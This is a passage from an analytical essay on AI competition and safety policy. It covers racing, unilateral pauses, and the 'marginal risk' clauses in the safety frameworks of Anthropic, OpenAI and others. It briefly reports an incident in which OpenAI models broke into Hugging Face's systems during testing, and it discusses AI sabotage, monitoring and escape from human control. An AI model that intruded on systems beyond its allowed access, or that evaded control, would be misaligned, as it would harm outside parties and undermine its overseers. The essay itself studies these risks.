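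His emphasis on low cost comes from farm animal welfare, which Open Philanthropy funded. Campaigners got many companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs, and he thinks they succeeded because the change cost the companies little and still helped the animals. In AI, this advice can favour the global ratio over the developer's own. If A adopts a safety measure worth 2 units and no rival does, the world's total rises by 2. If A and all five rivals adopt a cheap measure worth half a unit, the total rises by 3, but a developer looking only at its own ratio would choose the first measure.

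In *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on the 2023 statement, Matuschak objects that the company never explains why other developers would pay attention to its safety work. Another of his objections is that the statement leaves out the incentives of founders, funders and employees, who all stand to gain from going faster. Karnofsky's interview partly answers the first objection. He points out that training on human ratings spread throughout the industry, though he concedes that some people see this as proof that the technique was a commercial innovation all along.

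Political influence is harder to assess, because a company can use it to support or oppose regulation. Critics argue that a developer dependent on investors will resist any law that would slow it down substantially. They cite Anthropic's response to the RAISE Act, a New York bill on frontier AI safety. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the bill's definitions were too broad and its fines could threaten smaller companies. The bill's sponsor called this misleading, since the bill covered only developers that spend more than $100 million on computing for their final training runs. Defenders reply that a company has less reason to oppose a rule that slows it and its competitors equally. Carlsmith thinks he might have pushed harder for regulation than Anthropic did, and he is wary of any argument that relies on the company doing good things at a crippling cost to its business.

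### Spending a lead on caution

A company that is ahead can in principle take precautions that would ruin a company that is behind. Karnofsky calls the burden of such precautions a "safety tax" and thinks Anthropic can bear it because many of its best people joined to work on safety. He had doubted that a company could compete at the frontier and still put safety first, but the results so far have been better than he expected. He accepts that fiercer competition could leave no room for such precautions.

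Anthropic once used a lead this way. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying Claude only when the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. But such leads are short. If good open-weight models are about three months behind, the leader's margin over its closest rival is probably even shorter. That is far less time than the safety research in Gan's scenario would need.

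By February 2026 Karnofsky was arguing that responsible developers should not commit to slowing down alone. He expected companies just behind to treat the pause as an opportunity and the public to take it as a false alarm. He describes a wide grey zone in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic introduced stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping people build weapons. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky also thinks a company with a good chance of winning is more credible when it proposes that everyone stop.

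He does not rule out stopping alone. In the interview he said he would want no part in developing an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. Short of that, his decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade governments or other companies to act.

A lead therefore has fewer uses than the premise suggests. A company that will not slow down in the grey zone can use its lead to do more safety research and build better safeguards, which adds to its safety, but its capability keeps growing too. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may reach a point where it should leave the race on its own and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that it would do so, given the commercial momentum against it.

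## The view that only the global ratio counts

Anthropic's defenders justify its place at the frontier by what it does for the rest of the world. Critics accept that standard but think Anthropic fails to meet it. They don't consider it an achievement for a developer to improve its own ratio if its advances leave the world with less safety per unit of capability, however sincere its staff are.

### A catastrophe can start at any developer

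In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced the activity to its own testing. Better safeguards on Anthropic's or Google's models would not have prevented it.

A hypothetical example illustrates how little one careful developer can do alone. Suppose the developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, each of its five rivals has a 5 percent chance, and these chances are independent. The combined risk is 23.4 percent. If the careful developer eliminates its own risk, the combined risk falls only to 22.6 percent. That gain disappears if the developer's advances raise each rival's risk from 5 percent to about 5.2 percent. If the advances raise each rival's risk to 6 percent, the combined risk is 26.6 percent.

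Anthropic accepts the premise that catastrophic risk depends on the actions of all frontier developers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that this was the company's main justification for rewriting its safety policy in February 2026. Anthropic concludes that it should not slow down alone, while its critics think it should take into account how its advances affect other developers.

Even perfect alignment at the leading developer would leave much of the danger in place. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists five ways that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. A misaligned system could take over, or someone could misuse an obedient one. A state could start a war to stop an enemy from getting AGI. Rapid disruptions could accumulate until society breaks down, and people could gradually hand over power to AI systems that each do as they are told. Alignment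 removes only the first of these dangers, and it has to hold for every later system too.

### Less time at each level of capability

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write mainly about governments, especially that of the United States, but their argument about time applies to any developer that speeds up progress at the frontier. They start from a simple model by Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its capability stays within its "safety range", the level of capability it can develop or deploy safely. Safety research extends the range, and testing shows how close the developer is to its limit. But testing is of little use if the developer cannot stop when the results are bad. Racing therefore reduces the value of much existing safety research, including tests for dangerous capabilities and audits of models' goals.

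Racing also leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose, for simplicity, that AI development goes twice as fast when an actor races. Safety researchers then have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

Suppose each level of capability lasts 12 months at normal speed. Suppose also that safety researchers get more done with better models, as advocates of frontier research expect, so that their monthly output doubles at each level.

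| Level of capability | Safety work per month | Total at normal speed | Total at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 unit | 12 units | 6 units |
| 2 | 2 units | 24 units | 12 units |
| 3 | 4 units | 48 units | 24 units |
| All work before level 4 | | 84 units | 42 units |

The faster world has done half as much safety work as the slower one when it reaches level 4, even though better models help researchers equally in both. But after 18 months it has done 42 units, while the slower world has done 24. A company that races can therefore truthfully say that it has made safety research happen sooner.

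Which comparison matters depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from AI reaching a certain capability, such as the ability to escape human control, the safety work must be finished before then, so the slower world does better. If AI could help remove a danger people already face, the date matters too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume that risk usually rises with capability, which seems right for the dangers that worry frontier developers most.

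The example also assumes that racing leaves the monthly amount of safety work unchanged at each level. If developers put twice as many people and chips into safety research when they doubled their speed, they might lose no safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the opposite, because fierce competition gives companies a reason to move people and AI labour into capability research.

Money cannot speed up everything. Legislation takes time, particularly in a democracy, and so does negotiating an agreement between the United States and China that would keep the loser of a race from starting a war. Racing developers also have more reason to keep their work secret, which makes it harder for the public to discuss what they are doing.

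### A head start or more safety research

Some organisations think that they should build powerful AI first because they have "the purest motivations". Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone can keep a large lead. They also argue that, even if a lead did last, the organisation might reduce risk more by putting the same resources into safety research.

They advise researchers to choose problems that are important, tractable and neglected. Advancing general capability is "obviously not neglected", so one more team working on it adds little that others would not do anyway. They also reject the claim that safety researchers must advance capability to study long-term problems, because researchers already have plenty of neglected problems to work on and can use the capabilities that other people develop.

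A lead might also have to be very large to be worth much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being one level ahead would let anyone dominate their competitors. That might take something more like being at level 30 when everyone else is at level 15.

The advice to move resources is more convincing for a researcher or a donor than for a company. A researcher can choose to work on safety, but investors who gave a company money to build products won't usually let it spend all of that money on research that earns nothing. Anthropic's realistic alternative to racing may be to become a much smaller organisation that does only safety research. Whether that would do more good depends on how much of Anthropic's frontier work spreads to others, and on how much safety research it would have funded if it had stayed in the race.

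### What the view recommends

The simplest recommendation is to do safety work that adds little capability. In the six-developer example, if developer A adds 1.5 units of safety and no capability, the global ratio rises from 0.32 to 0.35 even if no rival copies anything. If each rival picks up 10 percent of the safety work, the ratio rises to 0.365. It fell to 0.304 when A's advance included 2 units of capability and most of that capability leaked.

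Some safety methods are better suited than others to improving the global ratio. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that training a model on its users' preferences tends to make it more generally capable, because users prefer smarter models. They suggest training it on more lasting human values instead. They also want researchers to make safety features cheaper so that developers of later systems include more of them.

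A developer could also stay somewhat behind the frontier by releasing only models about as strong as those already available. It would still have a product to sell and fairly recent models to study, but it would not be the first to show rivals what is possible. One critic of Anthropic proposes competing on ease of use, and suspects that a model 25 percent worse would not be much less profitable. This is a guess, and it might be wrong for a company that has to train expensive models without having the best product.

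In a June 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a rule for anyone who wants to slow AI that improves itself. The company with the best model would not use it for frontier research, but everyone else could. Howard thinks the frontier would then stand still by definition, though a rival could use the model to overtake the leader and push the frontier forward. Howard does not want a slowdown himself. He objects that Anthropic uses its best model for frontier research while warning about where such research leads.

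The third possibility is to press for a rule that binds every frontier developer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the choice with a simple game. If two actors both hold back, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each gets 1. Advocates of racing would make this 2, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower it because of the dangers.

Racing still gives an actor more points whatever the other does, 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So the game does not show that anyone should stop alone. But each actor now loses 2 points instead of 1 if they fail to agree. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they are unsure what an actor should do if its opponent is certain to race. Their case depends on actors being able to influence whether their opponents race, through cooperation and perhaps deterrence.

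Support for a common rule grew after the Hugging Face incident. Scott Alexander's July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, describes an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter.

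Governments may not agree to a pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary as saying that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that the major powers would not trust one another or welcome inspections, and that nobody could enforce a pause on a large country that refused.

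Critics reply that developers help determine what is politically possible. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in February 2026, one critic wanted Anthropic to tell the public loudly that a pause is possible and desirable. Karnofsky, replying to a different critic there, wrote that political will for slowing AI had fallen well short of his hopes, and that he saw even less for an immediate pause. The employees' letter came five months later, so his assessment may be out of date, at least for opinion inside the companies.

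### The dispute over Claude 3

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, people who follow AI safety argued about staying behind the frontier. Many had believed that the company would not advance the frontier with a release. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a later forum post, says that Amodei had given the investor Dustin Moskovitz the impression of a commitment "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", but that this was not a firm public commitment. Another person who spoke to Amodei in 2022 had understood that Anthropic would train models at the frontier for research but release only its second-best ones.

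Anthropic's announcement claimed that Claude 3 set new industry benchmarks, and critics saw this as a broken promise. An Anthropic employee blamed an honest miscommunication that had grown as people repeated it, and said staff had described only a general strategy of thinking carefully about releases.

Whether the release did any harm is a separate question. One participant doubted that OpenAI would learn much from Claude 3 or cut its safety testing much to catch up, partly because Claude 3 was only slightly better than what OpenAI already had. In a poll at the time, most respondents did not think the release had increased AI risk, though one critic objected to treating this as approval of Anthropic's decision.

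*Anthropic AI made the right call*, a post from April 2024, went further and argued that the release would slow AI down. If OpenAI alone had the best model, it could charge high prices and attract a lot of investment. If several companies had similar products, investors could not tell which would win and would expect lower profits. AI investment has grown since then, which counts against this prediction, although nobody knows how much a monopolist would have raised.

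The milder defence has also become less convincing. Claude 3 roughly matched its competitors, so their developers could not learn much from it. Now that Anthropic is ahead, its releases show rivals things they have not yet done themselves.

The fullest recent version of the criticism starts with events before Anthropic existed. Its author argues that the company's future founders, while at OpenAI, sped up the whole industry with GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling laws. Google's leaders declined to pool their computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them, and Chinese investors also waited for ChatGPT. In the author's view, nothing Anthropic did later could make up for the lost time. The author admits that this is not a balanced analysis, and the estimate that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years is a guess. Still, this history is a good reason to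 worry about whoever goes first, because rivals held back until someone else had shown that the investment would pay.

Another critic guesses that if the average frontier company does 100 units of harm per dollar, Anthropic does 75. This critic believes that a superintelligence would be a bit less likely to kill everyone if Anthropic controlled it, but that Anthropic still makes things worse by adding competition. On this view, a developer can have a better ratio than its competitors and still worsen the global ratio.

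### What a follower would lose

Anthropic mainly objects that a developer that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research and to influence others. Alexander expects that if the most safety-conscious company stopped altogether, its staff would join competitors, its cloud providers would find other customers, and it could no longer lobby for better solutions. AI development might even speed up if the leading project gained the talent and chips.

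Anthropic made a similar point in June 2026. Dawn's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns humans risk losing control* quotes the company as saying that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" but would not produce the wider deliberation it thinks is missing.

These objections are much stronger against stopping than against staying a few months behind. A company slightly behind the frontier can keep its staff and customers and study models nearly as strong as the best. But it loses the chance to find a new problem before anyone else releases a model that has it. The main disagreement is over whether that chance is worth accelerating AI progress.

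A developer that falls behind has a harder time keeping its influence. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post from mid-2026, proposes that Anthropic stop capability work for three months, put everything into safety and let outsiders verify it. The post's main evidence that this could move governments is that the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency called for a national AI safety institute after Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release. But Anthropic could send that signal only because it had built a model that worried people, and a follower without such a model could not have done the same. Commenters also doubted that a pause over a less specific danger would have the same effect, and one thought that a company could try it only once.

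### Whether a small effect excuses a developer

Another reply is that one developer barely changes the global ratio, so the ratio is a poor guide to what that developer should do. Alexander, for example, thinks removing any one company would slow AI by less than 10 percent.

This confuses what matters with what an actor can affect. A doctor has almost no influence on a country's death rate, but the point of the doctor's work is still to prevent deaths. Similarly, a developer that can change the global ratio only slightly should try to change it in the right direction. It gains nothing by focusing on its own ratio instead, which is easier to change but matters mostly for its effect on everyone else. Defenders of frontier work who say that Anthropic has a large influence on its rivals' safety also need a reason to think that it has little influence on those rivals' speed.

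The reply does succeed against anyone who judges a developer by whether the global ratio rose or fell. Suppose the ratio would have fallen from 0.32 to 0.28 without A's work, but falls only to 0.30 with it. A has done well even though the world's ratio has dropped. The right comparison is between the world with A's work and the world without it, although nobody can observe the world without it directly.

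A small benefit is also enough to offset a small effect on speed. Suppose AI would advance 10 percent more slowly without a certain company, which is Alexander's upper limit. A level of capability that now lasts 12 months would then last about 13.3. The company's presence leaves the world with more safety research at each level only if more than 10 percent of the world's safety research would disappear without it. In general, the share of safety research that would disappear without the company has to be larger than the share of speed that would disappear. Work that its researchers would otherwise do elsewhere does not count toward the company's share of safety research. A company with a large safety team might well pass this test, but nobody has measured either share.

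Each frontier developer may be right that it barely affects the global ratio, but together they determine it. This supports a common rule rather than each developer looking after its own ratio. Alexander opposes stopping alone, but he wants each company to say publicly that it would slow down if all its competitors did, even at the risk of an antitrust lawsuit.

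## The view that safeguards should depend on competitors

Several AI companies have written a third view into their safety policies. On this view, a developer should hold itself to a high standard when its competitors do the same, or when its lead is large enough to allow it. Otherwise it should judge its models by their *marginal risk*, the risk they add to a stated baseline, such as the models that competitors already offer.

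A company's refusal to help build a biological weapon does little good if the user can turn to a competitor's equally capable model. A careful developer may therefore wonder why it should keep paying for safeguards that barely make the world safer. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 policy brief from the research centre GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues call this intuition reasonable but doubt that companies can act on it safely.

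Even if attackers can switch models easily, the reasoning works only for some kinds of danger. In the six-developer example, suppose developer A cuts its safety from 6 units to 2.5. Its ratio drops from 0.60 to 0.25, the same as its rivals'. This does no damage if all the danger comes from the weakest developer, whose ratio is still 0.25. But if the danger depends on everyone's safeguards together, the damage is considerable, because the global ratio falls from 0.32 to 0.25.

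### Choosing the baseline

Companies like to assess marginal risk because absolute risk is hard to estimate. Catastrophes are rare, and nobody has good data on how likely an AI system is to cause one. It is easier to ask whether a new model adds risk compared with some baseline. The baseline could be what people can do unaided, the AI available at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model.

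Williams and colleagues object to measuring marginal risk against competitors, not to marginal risk in general. Other industries rarely use such a baseline. European transport regulation, for example, requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. A regulator would be unlikely to let an airline relax its precautions because more passengers had died on a competitor's flights. Biologists sometimes argue that one more laboratory working on a familiar virus adds little risk, but they work under much stricter regulation than AI companies.

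A competitor baseline also changes over time, and a developer may be partly responsible for the change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines marginal risk analysis as a comparison that accounts for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But some of those risks may have been avoidable. When A's advances leaked in the earlier example, each rival's capability rose from 8 units to 9.6. At its next assessment, A would treat the extra 1.6 units as part of the baseline, although they came from its own work.

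A baseline with a fixed date avoids this problem. Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for deciding whether a model can replace the few experts able to design new biological weapons. If every company's models improve together, the danger still shows up in that comparison.

### From an emergency exception to the main principle

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out the safeguards that each level of capability would require, and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. The only exception for competitors was an "extreme emergency", in which a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. Anthropic might then loosen its own restrictions, but only in consultation with governments.

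Version 2.0, in October 2024, contained a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation. Unlike the 2023 exception, which would have let Anthropic help stop a reckless developer, this one applied when Anthropic's restraint would no longer achieve much.

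The broader exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the pause commitment to be binding. The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) encouraged that reading by describing the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

In version 3.0, published in February 2026, Anthropic made the dependence on competitors explicit. It argued that for society "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". In an accompanying statement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: tests of dangerous capabilities had proved too ambiguous to convince other people that the risks were high, governments had moved slowly and were paying more attention to competitiveness, and some of the safeguards needed for more capable models might be impossible for one company to implement alone.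 The research organisation RAND has said that meeting its strictest standard for protecting models from theft is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it would easily meet them. It thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy, so it separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current version has four capability thresholds:

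| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve current protections, including filters and security controls | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more dangerous |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new types | Extend protections of at least current strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against state-level theft |
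| Commit sabotage from a trusted position | Publish an account of the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that they will not commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, and test alignment systematically | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious insiders and AI systems with dangerous goals |

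Anthropic expects to satisfy the first and third recommendations by itself but doesn't guarantee it. The gap between its own plan and the recommendations is widest for automated research, where a company could complete all the work in the plan and still be unable to make the argument that the recommendation requires. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations in general that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

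Later versions have kept this structure. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, mainly revised the threshold for automated research and the rules for publishing risk assessments. It was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

### The three competitor scenarios

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which Anthropic's obligations depend on what competitors do. Two of these can require a delay, and both involve "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It would also consider the threshold met if AI progress became twice as fast, provided that automation was a plausible cause and even greater acceleration seemed likely.

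In the first scenario, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay development and deployment until it has made a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But this obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If the safety work took eight months and the lead lasted three, the policy would require at most about three months of delay.

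The second scenario applies if every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that its risks are contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary. This obligation holds only if Anthropic has strong evidence about all of them, so a single careless competitor would remove it.

In the third scenario, which is not limited to highly capable models, a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything to do so. This is the only one of the three scenarios in which one competitor's good behaviour is enough to oblige Anthropic to act.

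The appendix doesn't require Anthropic to delay in a close race against at least one careless competitor, the situation that most worries both Anthropic and its critics. It also doesn't require a delay if Anthropic lacks the evidence to tell which scenario it is in, which Anthropic expects to happen often. Clear evidence that no competitor is close may be especially hard to get, because companies keep their strongest models private for a time. Anthropic promises to use its best judgment in unclear cases, and says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover.

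### When marginal risk decides the matter

Anthropic can still go ahead when it believes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but the policy then requires more explanation and, in some cases, approval from more people.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. In it, the company has to state the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when it thinks its models add little to the risk others have already created. If it relies partly on this low marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must describe any benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

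Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must approve it too. Anthropic does not define "a major role".

Outside experts must review a report if it covers highly capable models and leaves out information readers need to judge its conclusions. These experts see a nearly complete version, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. But they will have trouble checking the comparison with competitors, because Anthropic can show them only its own evidence.

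### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks published by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The six were from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. It lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Anthropic's clause of the time did not require its safeguards to stay more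 protective than the competitor's, but Anthropic did promise to lobby for regulation.

OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). An overhead that large would give any company a reason to want an exception that applies when competitors don't use such monitoring.

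It is unclear whether the competitor clause is still in effect. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its newer practices, such as writing structured safety arguments before continuing a training run.

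Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, did not mention competitors in this way. The second, in February 2025, warned that the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision, under which it may relax the recommended security for a model that is no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. The company still argued that some measures protect society only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection.

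The narrower provision is easier to defend than a general exception. This kind of security protects a model from theft, and a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is free to download. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to accept the same comparison with open models for security risks. Williams and colleagues think it is less clear that the code allows such comparisons for other safety risks.

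Meta's wording goes further than OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's. Under its February 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical level only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this means that if two companies' models could each help someone carry out the same attack, neither would be critical. Microsoft and Amazon were vaguer. Microsoft considered what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon compared its models with public research and existing tools.

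### Three judgments that can go wrong

A company that wants to relax its safeguards on these grounds must determine that a competitor's model has crossed a dangerous threshold, that the competitor lacks equivalent safeguards, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues point out that companies do not explain in their frameworks how they make these judgments.

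A company may easily overestimate what a competitor's model can do. Companies struggle to assess even their own models, as Anthropic did when it strengthened its protections in May 2025. To assess a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on public statements, which can be incomplete, exaggerated, or based on different tests.

A company may also underestimate its competitor's safeguards. Companies keep some safeguards secret for security or commercial reasons, and others do not show in a model's behaviour. Two companies may get equally good protection from different methods. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, let alone anyone else's. Both mistakes make relaxing safeguards look safer than it is, and a company under commercial pressure has little incentive to look for them.

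Total risk is hard to judge even with perfect information about the competitor. For deliberate misuse, copying a competitor's weaker safeguards leaves total risk unchanged only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using both models together. Williams and colleagues think the first two conditions are questionable and the third is unlikely to hold. An attacker may know only the most famous product, or lack the skill to run an open-weight model. Models with different strengths may also be more useful together than alone. A well-known company therefore has less excuse for copying the safeguards of an obscure one.

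The number of accidents depends on how many people use a model. Suppose a chatbot with 10 million users sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. If a company with 100 million users relaxes its chatbot's safeguards to match, eleven times as many people will be using a dangerous chatbot, even though the second chatbot is no worse than the first.

The competitor comparison is even weaker for loss of control. If one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, adding a second with an independent 1 percent chance nearly doubles the risk. The risk could be higher still if escaped models helped one another.

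The competitor baseline is therefore easiest to defend for misuse by informed attackers who already have an equally good alternative. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses were broader, covering whole categories of dangerous capability.

### How standards could fall

Williams and colleagues describe two ways such clauses could weaken safety across the industry. One is a race to the bottom, in which a single company abandons its safeguards and the others relax theirs to stay competitive.

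OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer is meant to prevent this. If companies judged one another accurately, the promise would stop the clause from pushing the industry's lowest standard lower. But it would still allow every careful company to weaken its safeguards almost to that standard.

If developers misjudge each other's safety, even the lowest standard among them can fall. Suppose two developers each have 6 units of safety, and each underestimates the other by 1 unit. The first thinks its rival has 5 units and lowers its own safety to 5.5, believing it is still more protective. The second thinks the first now has 4.5 and drops to 5. The first then thinks its rival has 4 and drops to 4.5. Both believe they are keeping the promise, and nothing in the rule stops them from going lower.

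The other danger is that safeguards weaken gradually without anyone noticing. Each company may be right that its own change adds little risk, but the changes accumulate. If six developers each relax their safeguards three times, and each time consider a 5 percent increase in total risk too small to matter, those 18 decisions raise the total risk to about 2.4 times its starting level. Developers would miss this increase if they measured risk against a baseline that moves with competitors' models instead of a fixed one.

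Courts may not accept the excuse either. Williams and colleagues imagine someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal disease. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. An AI company that weakened a safeguard it had introduced would also struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

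The companies mainly answer that a strict promise achieves little if only one of them keeps it. In 2025, OpenAI argued that its safeguards would reduce risk less if a competitor's model had none. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

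In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) agrees with Karnofsky that competition can also raise standards. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Williams and colleagues themselves note that strong safeguards can attract customers and prepare a company for later regulation. Insofar as this is true, companies have less need of an exception for competitors.

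### GovAI's verdict on version 3.0

Soon after Anthropic released its new policy, two researchers who had worked on the 2025 brief reviewed it for GovAI. Their first reaction was rather negative, because dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release unacceptably risky models. A pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else. A report in which Anthropic admits a high risk but justifies releasing the model will not get the same attention.

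GovAI became more positive about the change on closer reading. It had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the exception in the old policy had made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional. If Anthropic had left the promise to pause in its policy and obeyed it, it might have fallen behind. If it had used the exception instead, it would have had an incentive to call its marginal risk small even when it was not. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. GovAI preferred an open change of policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

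GovAI also welcomed the Risk Reports and the public list of safety goals, and noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and largely judges its own progress. GovAI thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for safety work or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. And if the problem is that companies cannot act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return.

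The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was harsher, arguing that Anthropic had broken promises on which people had based important decisions.

GovAI points out another change, which deserves more weight than GovAI's overall verdict suggests. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors lacked similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. Competitors are hard to judge, so Anthropic will often be unsure whether these conditions hold. This uncertainty used to favour the stronger safeguards but now favours the weaker ones. The old starting point was worth less if Anthropic could never have reached it, which may be true of the strictest security standards but is less obviously true of delaying a model.

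### The policy in late 2026

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

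The first competitor scenario could apply to models that Anthropic is about to develop, but Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor was close to catching up. Otherwise, it would have to delay only if all the relevant competitors had strong safety arguments and its own safeguards fell short of theirs.

Anthropic still chose to slow down, and on 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft, and might extend the delay if dissatisfied with its progress by January. Amodei described the decision as proactive rather than a response to an incident. In April, Anthropic had clarified in version 3.1 that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.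 A voluntary delay can reduce risk as much as a required one, but competitors and governments cannot count on it in advance.

The announcement also showed that Anthropic's own plans can differ widely from what it recommends for everyone. Amodei wants every developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. For now, Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

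## How capability gains reach competitors

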